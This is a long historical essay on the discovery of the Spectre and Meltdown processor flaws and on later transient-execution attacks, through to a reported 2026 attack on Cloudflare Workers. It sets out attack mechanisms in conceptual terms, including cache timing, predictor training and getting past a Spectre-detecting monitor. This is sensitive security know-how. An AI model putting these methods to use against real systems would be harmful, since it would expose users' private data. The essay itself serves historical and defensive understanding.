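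At about this time Bruce Dawson, a programmer working on Microsoft's Xbox 360, which came out in 2005, discovered the other half of the problem while trying to explain some crashes. *Finding a CPU Design Bug in the Xbox 360* (Tsai, 2018) reproduces part of his account. The console's processor had a special instruction that fetched data straight into the nearest cache and skipped the next one. This was fast, but the copy could stop matching the rest of memory, so programmers were supposed to use the instruction only where that did no harm. Games crashed even when the program never officially reached the instruction. Dawson realised that the branch predictor sometimes caused the processor to run it speculatively, and that the processor could not cancel the fetch once it had begun.

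Hackaday's *Speculative Execution Was A Troublemaker For Xbox 360* (2018) adds that extensive testing confirmed this, and that as far as Dawson recalls no published game used the instruction. So more than ten years before Spectre, Dawson had proof that a discarded instruction could change the cache with lasting effects on a program. He sensibly treated it as a reliability problem, because that was the problem he had. To turn it into a leak, he would have had to imagine an attacker who makes the fetched address depend on a secret.

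The security researchers Zhenghong Wang and Ruby Lee came close to finding the flaw. Their 2006 paper on leaks caused by processor architecture, which Hill and colleagues cite as an early landmark, includes a covert channel built on speculation in Intel's Itanium. On that processor, the program itself marks certain reads for early execution, and the chip can postpone an exception that such a read would cause. Wang and Lee used this behaviour to pass signals between programs. They explicitly connected speculation with leakage, but here too the sending program deliberately transmitted data it could already access. Itanium's kind of speculation was also unusual, so a reader could easily have thought the result applied only to that chip.

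Other researchers studied the branch predictor. By 2007 Onur Acıiçmez and others had recovered secret keys by observing how a victim's branches affected it. In 2016 Dmitry Evtyushkin and two colleagues examined the branch target buffer of an Intel Haswell chip and concluded that it used only the lowest 30 bits of a branch's address, so branches in different places could share an entry. They used these collisions only to learn where a victim program was located in memory, whereas Spectre variant 2 writes to a shared entry to steer the victim.

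By then, there was also a way to detect which memory a program had read, by timing accesses to the cache. Flush+Reload, published in 2014, applied this technique to reads that programs made in normal execution, not to speculative reads whose results the processor later discarded.

### Reading kernel addresses without reading the kernel

People came closest to finding the flaw when they were trying to work out where the kernel was in memory. Operating systems had begun to place the kernel at a random position each time the machine started, a defence called kernel address space layout randomisation. An attacker who has found a bug in the kernel often needs to know where things are in memory to exploit it, and randomisation hides those locations.

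In 2013 Ralf Hund, Carsten Willems and Thorsten Holz bypassed the randomization of kernel addresses with a timing attack that any program could run. The program tries to read a kernel address and catches the resulting exception. It then tries the same address again and times how long the second exception takes to arrive. If something is stored there, the processor has kept the address's translation from the first attempt, so the exception arrives sooner. By trying one address after another, the program builds a map of the kernel. Two groups published faster methods in 2016. One group wrapped the forbidden read in a transaction to suppress the exception, a technique that Meltdown's discoverers later used too.

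A program that does this has already run the first instruction of Meltdown. Meltdown adds a second instruction, directly after the forbidden read, that accesses a page chosen by the value. This step looks small in hindsight, but under the architecture's rules a forbidden read returns nothing, so anyone who relied on those rules had no reason to write an instruction that used the result.

Slides from the University of Virginia (2023) help show how closely the layout attacks are related to Meltdown. When a program reads memory, the processor has to translate the address and check whether the program has permission, and on Intel's chips these look like separate steps. The layout attacks timed what the translation left behind, while Meltdown uses the data that the chip delivers before the refusal takes effect. Researchers had thus shown publicly, more than once, that an Intel processor does part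 of the work for a read it is going to refuse, but no one asked how much of the work it does.

The flaw probably went unseen partly because the known leak seemed minor, since it revealed addresses rather than passwords. Even in its white paper on Spectre and Meltdown, Intel judged that breaking this randomisation with one of the related attacks might have low impact for most users. Researchers designed KAISER, a stronger separation between programs and the kernel, to stop the layout attacks. Lipp and colleagues later found that it also largely blocked Meltdown, which its designers had not intended.

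In December 2016, Ge, Yarom and Heiser (2016) measured the internal state that one program left behind for the next on recent Intel and ARM processors. They found no effective way to clear the branch predictor's state on recent Intel chips, and flushing every cache failed to close the cache channels on either architecture. A later version, *Your Processor Leaks Information*, states the general principle: any internal state that depends on what the processor ran earlier and affects the speed of what it runs next is a potential timing channel unless someone closes it.

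Taken literally, this principle includes the cache lines that discarded instructions leave behind. Yuval Yarom, one of the three researchers, had invented Flush+Reload with Katrina Falkner and later helped discover both Spectre and Meltdown. Yet the paper covers only how one program can observe another's past activity, and does not address whether that activity might include work the observed program was never supposed to do.

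### Rewards for speed, and why AMD escaped Meltdown

Kocher and colleagues blame a long-standing focus on performance for the layers of optimisation that introduced these risks. Hill and colleagues agree, and they also blame their own profession, because the committees that select papers for computer architecture conferences rewarded speed just as markets did. Dawson remembered the same priorities from the development of the Xbox chip.

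This explains well why the features exist, but it explains Meltdown less well, because AMD was under the same pressure, selling processors for the same software in the same market. AMD's processors also kept running past a forbidden read, but they did not pass on the forbidden data. Hill and colleagues explain that a design can achieve this by making any read that depends on a protected value wait until the permission check on that value is complete.

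None of the published accounts discussed here shows that AMD's engineers had seen the danger. Their processors were open to Spectre, which suggests that they did not have the general idea. They may have arranged the check as they did for reasons of circuit design, or out of ordinary caution about forbidden data. The protection also had limits, since later researchers found related effects on AMD chips, though not the reading of kernel memory that made Meltdown famous.

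AMD's processors weren't vulnerable to Meltdown, but the usual checks completely missed this difference between them and Intel's. For years, both companies' processors ran the same programs and produced the same final results, even though Intel's passed kernel data to instructions that weren't permitted to read it.

### Too few people, in separate rooms

Good evidence supports Schneier's explanation that the people able to find such flaws were busy with software. Sibert and colleagues had complained of the same neglect in 1995. Christian enjoyed their paper but thought such attacks ranked rather low in results for the effort. Luu, a former chip engineer, wrote in *We saw some really bad Intel CPU bugs in 2015* that he had come across several bugs in Intel's processors in the normal course of his work, just by checking things that did not seem obvious to him. He expected attackers to find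 many more once they realised how easy it was.

But Luu was worried about bugs that make a machine hang or reset. Those are visible as soon as somebody triggers one, so more people running more programs will find more of them. Extra people would have helped find Meltdown and Spectre only if they had asked a different question.

Security researchers mostly worked apart from the architects who designed processors. Hill and colleagues, several of whom are leading computer architects, write that many in their field regarded side channels as at most a modest concern for private companies. They add that architecture conferences published too few papers on attacks, while security conferences perhaps published too many. A commenter on Schneier's post, who said he had worked on processors at the level of logic gates, recalled that hardware engineers knew of many weaknesses but said little because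 they assumed the software people knew about them too. This is only one man's recollection, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

Even security specialists did not all read each other's work. When Kocher's timing attack became news in December 1995, Cohen (1995) objected in *Re: Timing Cryptanalysis Attack*, a post to a cryptographers' mailing list, that it was a special case of covert channels, which the designers of trusted systems had not overlooked. A few months later, Christian told readers of the same list that the search for covert channels in the paper by Sibert and colleagues was perhaps not what they were discussing.

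But the separation was never complete. Lee was a processor architect who published on security. Gernot Heiser, who worked with Ge and Yarom, designed operating systems. By 2016 a small group of researchers understood caches, predictors and kernels well, and had attacked all of them. If specialisation had been the only obstacle, they should have found Meltdown as soon as they began timing forbidden reads.

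To see the whole flaw, the people who knew parts of it needed to drop the belief that a discarded instruction has no effects worth examining. Designers relied on this belief when they let speculation run past a failed check, and cryptographers relied on it when they protected only the instructions that officially ran. The researchers who mapped the kernel held it too, even while issuing the same read that would have given them the kernel's contents. This belief explains more than the other proposed reasons do, because it is the only one that applies to people who had both the skill and the motive to look.

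The failure to combine the known parts is hard to separate completely from the other explanations. A larger or better connected field might have produced the idea sooner, and conferences that welcomed attacks on processors might have attracted people who would have thought of it. The omission also looks worse in hindsight than it was. Anyone reading the literature in 2010 would have seen dozens of odd processor behaviours that might be combined in thousands of ways, with nothing to show which pair mattered.

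The delay was also shorter than two decades for outside researchers. Cache attacks on cryptographic keys date from 2005, and a precise, general-purpose method for detecting what a program had left in the cache dates from 2014. By 2017, Anders Fogh, Jann Horn and others were asking what traces speculative execution leaves behind. The manufacturers have less of an excuse, because they knew from the start how their chips handled a forbidden read.

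## How did several groups come to find it within one year?

Anders Fogh, a malware analyst at the German company G DATA who studied processors mostly in his spare time, was probably the first of the 2017 finders to connect speculation with kernel memory. Fogh (2018), in *Behind the scenes of a bug collision*, traces his part to August 2016, when he and Daniel Gruss of Graz University of Technology presented at a conference a new way to find the kernel's location in memory. The Taipei Times, citing interviews with several of the finders, reports that the two men shared a hotel room there and talked late into the night about the theory behind what became Spectre and Meltdown. Gruss told Fogh that chip makers would have caught such an obvious flaw during testing. In November Fogh raised the idea with Gruss's colleague Michael Schwarz, who thought Intel could not have made so large a mistake.

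Both men took Intel's testing as evidence on a question it did not cover, since the tests compared only official results. But Fogh had little evidence to the contrary. He had begun to believe that reading the kernel's contents might be possible, though he had no idea how.

He thought of the mechanism around the turn of the year, while preparing a talk about covert channels inside the processor. At first he planned only to redo the 2013 attack on the kernel's layout with speculative instructions. He called the project "undead KASLR", after the usual abbreviation for the randomisation of kernel addresses. He soon saw that the same trick might also reveal the contents of the kernel's memory.

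Fogh says that in March 2017 he got a Spectre-style attack to work on his laptop while sitting in the audience at a security conference. He had added the vulnerable code himself to a small program for running virtual machines, so the attack showed that the mechanism worked but did not threaten real software. Later that month he took the idea to Graz. Gruss, Schwarz and Fogh were all "super skeptical" and busy, so they finished another project first. Fogh returned to the problem in July, when his climbing partner was injured and he had free evenings.

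### A negative result

Fogh (2017), in *Negative Result*, published the outcome on 28 July. He had reasoned that a program could read kernel memory if four things were true of Intel's chips:

1. The processor keeps running later instructions after it has flagged a forbidden read.
2. Those instructions can do their work before the exception takes effect.
3. They can load data into the cache.
4. They receive the forbidden value.

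To give the later instructions time to run, he put the forbidden read after 300 additions, each of which depended on the result of the one before. The read could not retire until all the additions had, but the processor could execute it and the instructions after it in the meantime.

He ran the test on an Intel Core i3-5005U, starting with a kernel address that held zero. The instruction after the forbidden read fetched a location in his own memory, at an offset that depended on the forbidden value. Reading that location afterwards took 71 cycles on average, compared with 286 when he removed the second instruction. A discarded instruction had therefore left a measurable trace, which confirmed the first three assumptions.

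For the fourth, Fogh used a kernel address that held the value 4,096, which should have moved the trace one page along. The trace stayed where it was, as if the value had been zero. When he inserted an instruction that added 4,096, the trace moved as expected. He concluded that the chip carried out the forbidden read but withheld the result.

That conclusion was wrong. Horn later reported that such reads seem to return zeros when the kernel data is not sufficiently cached, at least after repeated attempts. Fogh had tried to get the data into the nearest cache with a prefetch instruction. When Horn did the same, his own attack stopped working, and he could not explain why. Either effect could account for Fogh's zeros. Fogh had the right idea and the right kind of measurement, but he got a false negative because of an experimental detail that nobody understood.

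Despite the failure, Fogh warned in a closing passage headed "Pandoras box" that discarded instructions leaked their results and that the processor kept speculating after an instruction violated the kernel's protection. He also thought an attacker could probably influence what the processor speculated on, for instance through the branch target buffer. According to the Taipei Times, this part of the post got little reaction.

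### Horn and the manuals

By then Jann Horn had told the manufacturers. According to *How a 22-Year-Old Discovered the Worst Chip Flaws in History* (Davies, 2018), he started reading Intel's processor manuals in late April 2017 to make sure the hardware could handle some demanding code he had written.

Intel's manuals already described the behaviour the attacks depend on. In one passage that Horn quotes, Intel says that on the Pentium Pro family and later processors, memory may be cached even if the program never accessed it in the normal sequence. In another, Intel warns that data may enter the cache "via the wrong path of a mispredicted branch". These remarks were meant to help programmers make their code correct or fast. Horn read them as a security researcher and asked whether the data left in the cache could reveal a secret. He realised that the kind of code he was working on might leak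 in this way, and further work on that idea led to variant 1 of Spectre.

Horn had help with variant 2 from Felix Wilhelm, a colleague in Zurich. Wilhelm had extended the 2016 research that used the branch predictor to locate a victim's code. Horn told Bloomberg he had "a big aha moment" when he saw that he could reverse the technique and use the attacker's branches to disturb the victim's predictions.

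Horn reported his findings to Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June. The Taipei Times dates his discovery of both flaws to April, but the June report did not mention Meltdown. Horn had just discovered Spectre, but he explains in a footnote that when he discussed whether a program could read kernel memory directly on Intel's chips, it seemed unlikely. He later tested it, found that it worked, and reported it before Fogh's post appeared.

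Gruss said afterwards that Horn had been "working from scratch", while the other teams had clues. Horn did have fewer clues than they did, and Fogh confirms that Horn reported first, without access to Fogh's work. But Horn knew the Graz group's research on timing, and he credits Wilhelm with the basic idea behind variant 2.

### KAISER, a defence against a lesser attack

The Graz researchers spent the first half of 2017 on a defence called KAISER, which they presented that June in *KASLR is Dead* (Gruss, Lipp and colleagues). KAISER gives each program two address maps, instead of a single map that includes the kernel. The map used while the program runs leaves out the kernel, except for a small part the processor needs to enter it. On entry, the processor switches to the second map, which contains the whole kernel. A program can then no longer find out where the kernel is by timing its failed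 reads.

Gruss's message *[RFC, PATCH] x86_64* (2017) offered the code to Linux developers on 4 May, with Fogh among those copied in. The only reason it gave for the change was that many researchers considered kernel address randomisation dead. By then the team had heard Fogh's proposal for reading the kernel's contents, but had not believed it.

KAISER stops Meltdown because the processor cannot fetch data from an address that has no entry in the map, so later instructions have no forbidden value to use before the exception stops them. When Lipp and colleagues later tested KAISER, they could read only the small part of the kernel that must stay in the map. The defence worked against an attack its designers didn't know about because it removed map entries that a whole family of attacks needed. If they had instead made exceptions take the same time for every address, they would have hidden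 the kernel's layout but not stopped Meltdown.

Gruss and colleagues were also lucky in which flaw KAISER covered. They had excluded the 2016 attack on the branch target buffer from its scope because that attack had its own low-overhead remedy and they could not reproduce it on their newer Intel chip, whose predictor nobody had yet reverse-engineered. At about the same time, Horn was developing that line of research into Spectre variant 2, and KAISER does not protect against Spectre.

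In the original measurements, KAISER's overhead was 0.28% of running time. Gruss, Hansen and Gregg (2018), in *Kernel Isolation*, later described that version as a proof of concept and found that the overhead varied enormously with the workload. In the autumn of 2017, Google, Amazon and Microsoft were working hard to get versions of KAISER into Linux, sometimes without saying why. Gruss told the Taipei Times that in one Amazon test the patch made certain operations take about 400% longer, and that Amazon still wanted every Linux user to have it.

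On 16 November, alkbyby (2017, *KAISER*) objected in a comment on the Linux news site LWN that "in case" was not enough justification for "such a massive price". The objection was reasonable given the patch's stated purpose. The Graz researchers concluded from the same facts that if large companies would accept such a slowdown to defend against a minor attack, they probably knew of a major one.

### The last groups to arrive

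On Sunday 3 December, Gruss, Schwarz and Moritz Lipp, each at home, tested whether Meltdown worked. Gruss told Reuters (Busvine, 2018, *Meet the researcher who hacked his own computer and discovered Meltdown flaw*) that he was shocked to see website addresses from his own browser in the output. They spent hours trying to prove that the result was a mistake. The next day they wrote to Intel, which replied on 13 December that Horn and others had found the flaw before them.

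Thomas Prescher, a former Intel engineer working at the Dresden company Cyberus Technology, had succeeded a few days earlier. He spent an evening in late November puzzling over Fogh's July post with friends, then went home and tried Fogh's idea. By two in the morning he had code that supported it. Cyberus told Intel at about the same time as Graz did.

Paul Kocher's group found Spectre separately. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, Daniel Genkin, Yuval Yarom and Mike Hamburg talked at a conference in California in the autumn of 2016 about whether attackers could exploit the design of processors. Genkin called it "just an idea floating around". They realized how serious it was only at the following year's conference, in Taiwan, where they met Kocher. He notified Intel in December, and the group learned afterwards that its work overlapped with Horn's.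 In mid-December, the Kocher, Cyberus and Graz groups came together to write the two papers.

| Finder | Where the idea came from | What they had, and when | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogh | Layout attacks and his own search for covert channels | Spectre-style demonstration, March 2017; failed Meltdown test, July | Public post, 28 July |
| Horn | Intel's manuals, then Wilhelm's work on predictors | Spectre by 1 June; Meltdown before 28 July | To manufacturers, from 1 June |
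| Genkin, Yarom, Hamburg and Kocher | Conversations from autumn 2016 | Spectre, during 2017 | To Intel, December |
| Cyberus | Fogh's post | Meltdown, late November | To Intel, early December |
| Graz | Fogh's conversations and the activity around KAISER | Meltdown, 3 December | To Intel, 4 December |

Not all the discoveries in the table were independent. Cyberus worked from Fogh's post. Lipp and colleagues credit their 2016 talks with Fogh, and say they began to investigate because of the activity around KAISER, which followed from Horn's report. That leaves three separate lines of discovery, which began with Fogh, Horn and the conversations in California. All three drew on the same published research, including the cache attacks that Yarom had helped invent.

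### What the new idea was

The new idea was to treat discarded execution as a sender that the attacker can steer.

Earlier researchers had found leaks from instructions whose results the processor kept. In Spectre and Meltdown, the leak comes from an instruction whose results the processor discarded, and the trace it leaves reveals the secret value itself. Bruce Dawson's crashes on the Xbox had revealed only that some discarded instruction had run.

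Steering means that the attacker decides what the processor will execute and discard, by writing the instructions in Meltdown and by training the predictor in Spectre. Kocher and colleagues describe Spectre as a combination of methods from side-channel attacks, fault attacks and return-oriented programming. In a fault attack, the attacker makes a device commit an error, usually by disturbing the hardware, and learns from the consequences. Return-oriented programming builds an attack out of fragments of the victim's code. Speculation made fault attacks much easier, because an attacker can make the processor guess wrongly, and the processor is designed to carry on when it does.

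This is an attack concept, meaning the idea of a whole class of attack rather than one instance of it. Someone could have the concept without knowing which chips pass forbidden values to later instructions. That depended on the chip's design, and outsiders could learn it only by experiment. Fogh had the concept but was wrong about which chips behaved this way.

### Did it take a new concept?

Fogh attributes the discoveries to shared earlier research rather than to somebody supplying a missing concept. He compares research on processors to mapping unknown country, where everyone starts from the same published frontier and so tends to take the same paths. By the end of 2016, researchers knew that a processor did more work than necessary on a forbidden read, that branch prediction leaked information, and that the pipeline might contain further channels. Meltdown was a single blind spot on this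 map, "surrounded on all sides".

His own career supports his view. In 2015 and 2016 he and Gruss repeatedly made the same discoveries separately, including a way to flip bits in memory from a web page, a cache attack that times the flush instruction, a side channel in memory chips, and the prefetch attack on the kernel's layout. They eventually stopped competing and worked together. Horn started from Intel's manuals, which contained much of what he needed, and this also counts against the idea of a great leap.

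Yet the map makes the last step look easier than it was. Fogh says nobody knew there was a bug in the blind spot, and he thinks most people did not believe there was one. The Graz researchers knew the surrounding work as well as anyone because they had done some of it, but they heard the idea from Fogh at least twice and turned it down.

The claim about concepts is right in one important respect. Each line of work reached the flaw by asking what speculation leaves behind. The usual tests didn't check for this, and none of these people found the flaw by running them for longer. But the idea had circulated for most of a year before anyone is known to have used it to read kernel memory. The obstacles during that time were disbelief, lack of time and the difficulty of the experiment.

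Disbelief may have been the largest obstacle. Fogh's post reported a failed attempt, but once Prescher took it seriously, he found the flaw in one night. The Graz group found it in a weekend, after the companies' behaviour had persuaded them that there was something to find. Both had a reason to try that autumn, though neither had a new concept.

Most of this history comes from what the finders remembered in early 2018, when credit for the discovery was at stake. Dated documents support its outline, above all Gruss's May message and Fogh's July post. The only evidence for Fogh's success in March, and for what Genkin and his friends had in mind in 2016, is their own word.

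### What simultaneous discovery shows

Two studies from 2017 estimated how often people independently rediscover flaws in ordinary software, which helps in judging how surprising it is that three lines of work met within a year. For the RAND Corporation report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart obtained a private collection of more than 200 exploits for flaws unknown to the software's makers, and checked which of the flaws had since become public. They estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection in a year. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used records of more than 4,300 flaws in products such as the Chrome browser and the Android system. They counted the flaws that more than one party had reported, and estimated that 15% to 20% are rediscovered within a year.

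The two figures differ partly because they measure different things. The RAND collection came from people who kept their finds secret and had good reason to prefer flaws that others would miss. Herr and colleagues studied popular products that many people were searching for flaws at the same time, and counted any duplicate report.

By either measure, the events of 2017 were unusual. If rediscoveries arrive independently and at a steady rate, a 20% chance of at least one in a year implies about a 2% chance of two or more. With RAND's figure, the chance of two or more is about 0.2%.

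A steady rate of discovery also fails to explain why nobody reported the flaw earlier. If outsiders had had a 20% chance of finding it in each year from 1995, the chance of its lasting until 2017 would have been under 1%. A rate high enough to make three finders in one year unremarkable would make two decades without a report practically impossible. So the chance of discovery must have risen steeply, and the obvious cause is the research on caches, predictors and kernel addresses published between 2013 and 2016. This calculation is rough, because the published rates describe software flaws that somebody has already found once, and people discuss Spectre and Meltdown in this connection because the discoveries coincided.

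Still, the numbers support Fogh's account of why the discoveries came so close together. A flaw that depends on an unfamiliar idea can be very hard to find for years, until published work on related topics allows several people to find it at about the same time. Whoever finds it first should expect others to find it soon, and so should a manufacturer that is quietly preparing a repair.

The coincidence is much weaker evidence about whether anyone had found the flaw earlier and kept quiet, because all the dates in the table belong to people who came forward. In the RAND collection, flaws stayed unknown to the public for an average of almost seven years after someone first found them.

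## What did researchers find once the idea was public?

*The Evolution of Transient-Execution Attacks* (Canella, Khasawneh and Gruss, 2020) reports that after January 2018 researchers expected to find more versions of Spectre but took Meltdown for a one-off. This was reasonable, since Meltdown came from a design choice that AMD had avoided, whereas Spectre exploited speculation itself. In January 2018, Schneier wrote that researchers now knew where to look and would find worse flaws, which would let an attacker change or delete another program's data.

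Hill and colleagues listed twelve variants known by October 2018, compared with three in January. In most, the attacker still steered execution that the processor would later discard and used it to send data, but one component of the attack was different.

### A grid of possible attacks

The names of the attacks soon became confusing. Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses*, replaced them with a classification by cause. It depends on what makes the processor run instructions it will later discard. The attack is a form of Spectre if the cause is a wrong prediction, and a form of Meltdown if the cause is a fault, meaning an exception for an error that the system can correct before the program continues. The classification ignores how the secret gets out, because an attacker can often replace the cache with another channel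 without changing the rest of the attack.

This sorting corrected some mistakes. For example, the attack known as Spectre variant 1.2, which transiently overwrites read-only memory, starts from a page fault. That makes it a form of Meltdown, and repairing the branch predictor would not have fixed its cause.

The classification divides the Spectre attacks by which of four predictors they mislead. Three of the predictors learn from past branches, and for these it also records which of four places the attacker uses to train the predictor. Suppose an attacker wants to mislead the check `n < count` in the address book. The attack described earlier trained the predictor on this same check, by sending the address book valid requests that made it run the check repeatedly. But the predictor may identify a branch by only part of its address, so the attacker may be able to train it with another check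 in the address book that shares the same entry. If programs share the predictor, the attacker can also train it from a separate program, using either a branch at the same address as the victim's or a branch at a different address that shares its entry.

| Attack | What the predictor guesses | Places of training already known | Places added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectre-PHT (variant 1) | Whether a condition will hold | 1 of 4 | 3 |
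| Spectre-BTB (variant 2) | Where a jump will lead | 3 of 4 | 1 |
| Spectre-RSB | Where a program will continue when a function ends | 4 of 4 | none |
| Spectre-STL (variant 4) | Whether a read depends on an earlier, unfinished write | does not apply | none |

The letters stand for the parts of the chip involved: the pattern history table, the branch target buffer, the return stack buffer, and store-to-load forwarding.

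Published attacks on the pattern history table had always trained it with the victim's own check. Canella and colleagues tried training it from the other three places, and all three worked on the Intel, AMD and ARM processors they tested. Attackers therefore no longer had to make the victim run the vulnerable check beforehand. Intel's SGX system, for example, keeps sensitive programs in protected areas of memory called enclaves, and some schemes allow an enclave to run only once. The earlier attacks could not work on such an enclave because they trained the table by running the enclave repeatedly, but an attacker can now train it from outside.

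The gap for the branch target buffer was the simplest case, in which the victim program's own activity causes the wrong prediction. For example, an address book might store people and companies differently and look up the right display code for each entry. After it has shown ten people, the processor predicts that the next entry will also need the code for people. If that entry is a company, the processor may briefly run the code for people on the company's data, treating one type of data as another. Manufacturers had begun to clear or divide the branch target buffer before a victim program starts, but this doesn't help when the victim trains the predictor after it has started. However, the attacker has less control than in the original variant 2, because the processor will only jump to places the victim really uses.

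### The new forms of Meltdown, and some failures

For Meltdown, the classification lists the exceptions a processor can raise and, for page faults, the protection bits that can cause them. Canella and colleagues went through the exceptions that nobody had properly tested and found two more that leaked data.

One flaw researchers found involved protection keys, which let a program lock part of its own memory against code it trusts less. On a rented Amazon server with an Intel processor, they read data that a program had locked this way.

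The other involved an instruction that checks an array index and raises an exception if the index is out of range. A programmer could use it in the address book instead of the `if`, which would leave no prediction for an attacker to influence. But the exception takes effect late, and until then the instructions that follow can use data from beyond the end of the list. Other researchers had noticed that a newer set of Intel instructions for the same purpose needed an extra barrier, but they had blamed the branch predictor. The older instruction also leaked on two AMD processors, which was the first demonstration of a Meltdown-type leak on AMD chips, although it did not expose kernel memory.

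These two attacks and the four new ways of training a predictor make up the paper's total of six new attacks. Its first version, from November 2018, gave the total as seven, which is the figure Schneier reported.

Six other types of exception showed no leak. For example, when a program divides by zero, Intel and AMD processors both continue past the error but pass a zero to later instructions, so there is nothing to steal. Canella and colleagues warned that some of their failures to find a leak might be due to their experiments. At least one of these negative results did not hold generally. They had found no leak from reads beyond the limit of a memory segment, but by 2020 Yuan Xiao and two colleagues had used an automated framework to find a variant on AMD processors that bypasses segment limits. As with Fogh's failed test in 2017, a careful negative result was weak evidence that the chip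 was safe.

The grid helped because it turned the vague question of whether more such attacks existed into a list of experiments. None of the six attacks required a new explanation of how processors leak. But the grid could only show gaps among the predictors, training places and exceptions its creators had thought to include.

### Foreshadow: data behind an absent page

In 2018, Jo Van Bulck and others published Foreshadow, an attack on Intel's SGX enclaves. Foreshadow showed that Meltdown was not a one-off.

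Enclaves had seemed immune to Meltdown, partly by accident. Meltdown exploits a late exception, but when an outside program reads enclave memory, the processor returns a dummy value and raises no exception. In Foreshadow, the attacker causes one by marking the enclave's page as not present in the address map, so the next read triggers a page fault. The attack can assume control of the map because SGX is supposed to protect an enclave even from a hostile operating system.

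At that point, the processor stops translating the address. But it searches its nearest cache in parallel with the translation, and may send the cache the physical address still written in the map entry. If the cache holds data from that address, the processor passes the data to later instructions regardless of permissions. The attacker then recovers the data as in Meltdown.

Canella and colleagues describe how researchers extended the attack beyond enclaves. When an operating system moves a page to disk, it can reuse the page's map entry to record where on the disk the page went. If that number is also a valid physical address, an ordinary program can read whatever the nearest cache holds for that address. A virtual machine controls the addresses in its own map, so it could read everything in the nearest cache, including data that belonged to the host or to other customers.

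KAISER had stopped Meltdown by removing the kernel from the memory map that programs use. Foreshadow showed that this kind of protection also depends on what is left in map entries marked absent. Meltdown performed a read that would have been valid for the kernel, but in Foreshadow the processor used a number that has no meaning as an address under the architecture's rules.

Thomas Prescher, who had reproduced Meltdown at Cyberus, found another variant in 2018 with Julian Stecklina. To save time when switching between programs, some operating systems left the previous program's values in the floating-point registers and marked those registers as unavailable. If the next program tried to use them, the processor raised an exception, but by then the program's transient instructions could already have read the old values. Linux had stopped doing this in version 4.6, before anyone published the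 attack. Hill and colleagues note that saving the registers at every switch is often faster on recent processors, so this may be another defence that was in place for reasons unrelated to the attack.

### Leaks from the processor's buffers

Intel's next chips included hardware repairs for Meltdown. Canella and colleagues tested one of these chips, a Whiskey Lake model, and could not read kernel memory on it. In 2019, three attacks called RIDL, ZombieLoad and Fallout showed that chips could resist the original Meltdown and still leak data.

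These attacks take data from small buffers inside the processor core. The line-fill buffer holds data on its way to the nearest cache, and the store buffer holds writes that have not yet reached that cache. Sometimes the processor has to abandon a read and start it again. In ZombieLoad, the abandoned read continues for a moment and can return old data from the line-fill buffer, including data that may belong to another program. In 2020, Canella and colleagues compared this to a well-known software error in which a program uses memory after giving it up.

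With Meltdown, an attacker chooses an address and reads the data stored there. An attacker who reads from the buffers has less control over which data they get, and Xiong and Szefer (2020) point out in *Survey of Transient Execution Attacks* that the attack code has to be synchronised with the victim to catch anything useful. But removing the victim's memory from the attacker's address map is no longer enough, because the attack doesn't need a valid address for the secret. One version of ZombieLoad worked even on Intel's Cascade Lake processors, which included fixes for Meltdown and for other buffer leaks.

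The clue had been in the Meltdown paper. Lipp and colleagues had read memory marked as uncacheable, so the data could not have come from a cache, and they traced the leak to the line-fill buffer.

In 2020, several of the same researchers reversed Meltdown in an attack called Load Value Injection. The attacker uses one of these effects to feed a false value to a victim's transient instructions, which then leak the victim's data. The 2020 review by Canella and colleagues compares this to how Spectre reversed earlier attacks on branch prediction. Load Value Injection is the closest of the attacks described here to Schneier's forecast, because it changes data inside another program. But the change affects only instructions that the processor will discard, and the attacker's aim is still to steal information.

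### Retbleed: a known exception to a repair

Google devised retpoline, an early software fix for Spectre variant 2. It replaces the jumps that variant 2 exploits with return instructions, which end a function and go back to the code that called it. Processors normally predict returns from the return stack buffer, a short list of recent calls. Randal (2023) explains in *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* that retpoline relied on attackers being unable to tamper with this list, but two groups showed in 2018 that attackers could.

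The list of return addresses is short, and a program that has made many nested calls can use it up. Intel processors from the Skylake generation on then predict the return from the branch target buffer, which retpoline was designed to avoid. Hill and colleagues described this exception and its remedy, which is to fill the list with harmless entries at certain points in the operating system's code. Canella and colleagues also wrote that this fallback to the buffer made attacks like variant 2 possible through returns.

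In 2022 Johannes Wikner and Kaveh Razavi published Retbleed, which attacks returns through the branch target buffer. According to Randal, it showed that retpoline does not protect Intel and AMD processors that fall back on that buffer for returns. By then, the weakness had been described in print for about three years or more. Many readers may have considered the matter settled because the warnings came with a remedy.

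Randal describes a similar gap in a hardware repair. Intel had improved the protection of the branch target buffer against variant 2, but Enrico Barberis and others found that the repair did not cover the branch history buffer, a record of recent branches that also influences prediction. An attacker could use this record to make the processor mispredict. The researchers also found cases in which a branch in one part of the kernel causes a misprediction in another. A barrier between programs and the kernel does not prevent this, because the branch that causes the misprediction is already in the kernel.

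### Apple's chips and a cloud service

Some newer processors also predict data. Researchers have attacked predictors of this kind in Apple's M2 and M3 chips to read sensitive data from the Safari and Chrome browsers (Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues, 2026, *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*). One of the attacks on Apple's chips, SLAP, was published in 2025.

Hill and colleagues had touched on this possibility when they described a common repair for variant 1. Programmers can add an arithmetic step that forces an array index into the permitted range, so that even transient instructions stay within the array. The repair works only if the processor doesn't guess the result of that step, and Hill and colleagues wrote that the value predictors of the time were generally not sophisticated enough to do so. The attacks on Apple's chips show that an assumption about what processors predict can become outdated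 when a manufacturer adds a new predictor, though they are not evidence that this particular repair has failed.

In August 2026, Schwarzl and colleagues published an attack on Cloudflare Workers, which runs customers' programs on servers near their users. To start programs quickly, the service runs thousands of customers' programs in one process and relies on the rules of the programming language to keep them apart. Cloudflare knew this exposed it to Spectre, so it had frozen the clock while a program was running, prohibited extra threads and shared memory, and installed a monitor that moved suspicious programs into their own processes.

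The monitor assumed that an attack would be too slow to steal anything important within 30 seconds. That was plausible, because the best earlier attack on the service leaked about two bits a minute, or one bit in 30 seconds. Schwarzl and colleagues overcame the protections one at a time:

- They got the time from another program over a network connection, since their own clock was frozen.
- They amplified the tiny difference between a cached and an uncached read until this distant clock could detect it.
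- They used a feature of the service to keep one run of the attack going for more than 20 hours.
- Their network traffic altered the measurements that the monitor used to recognise Spectre, so the attack went undetected.

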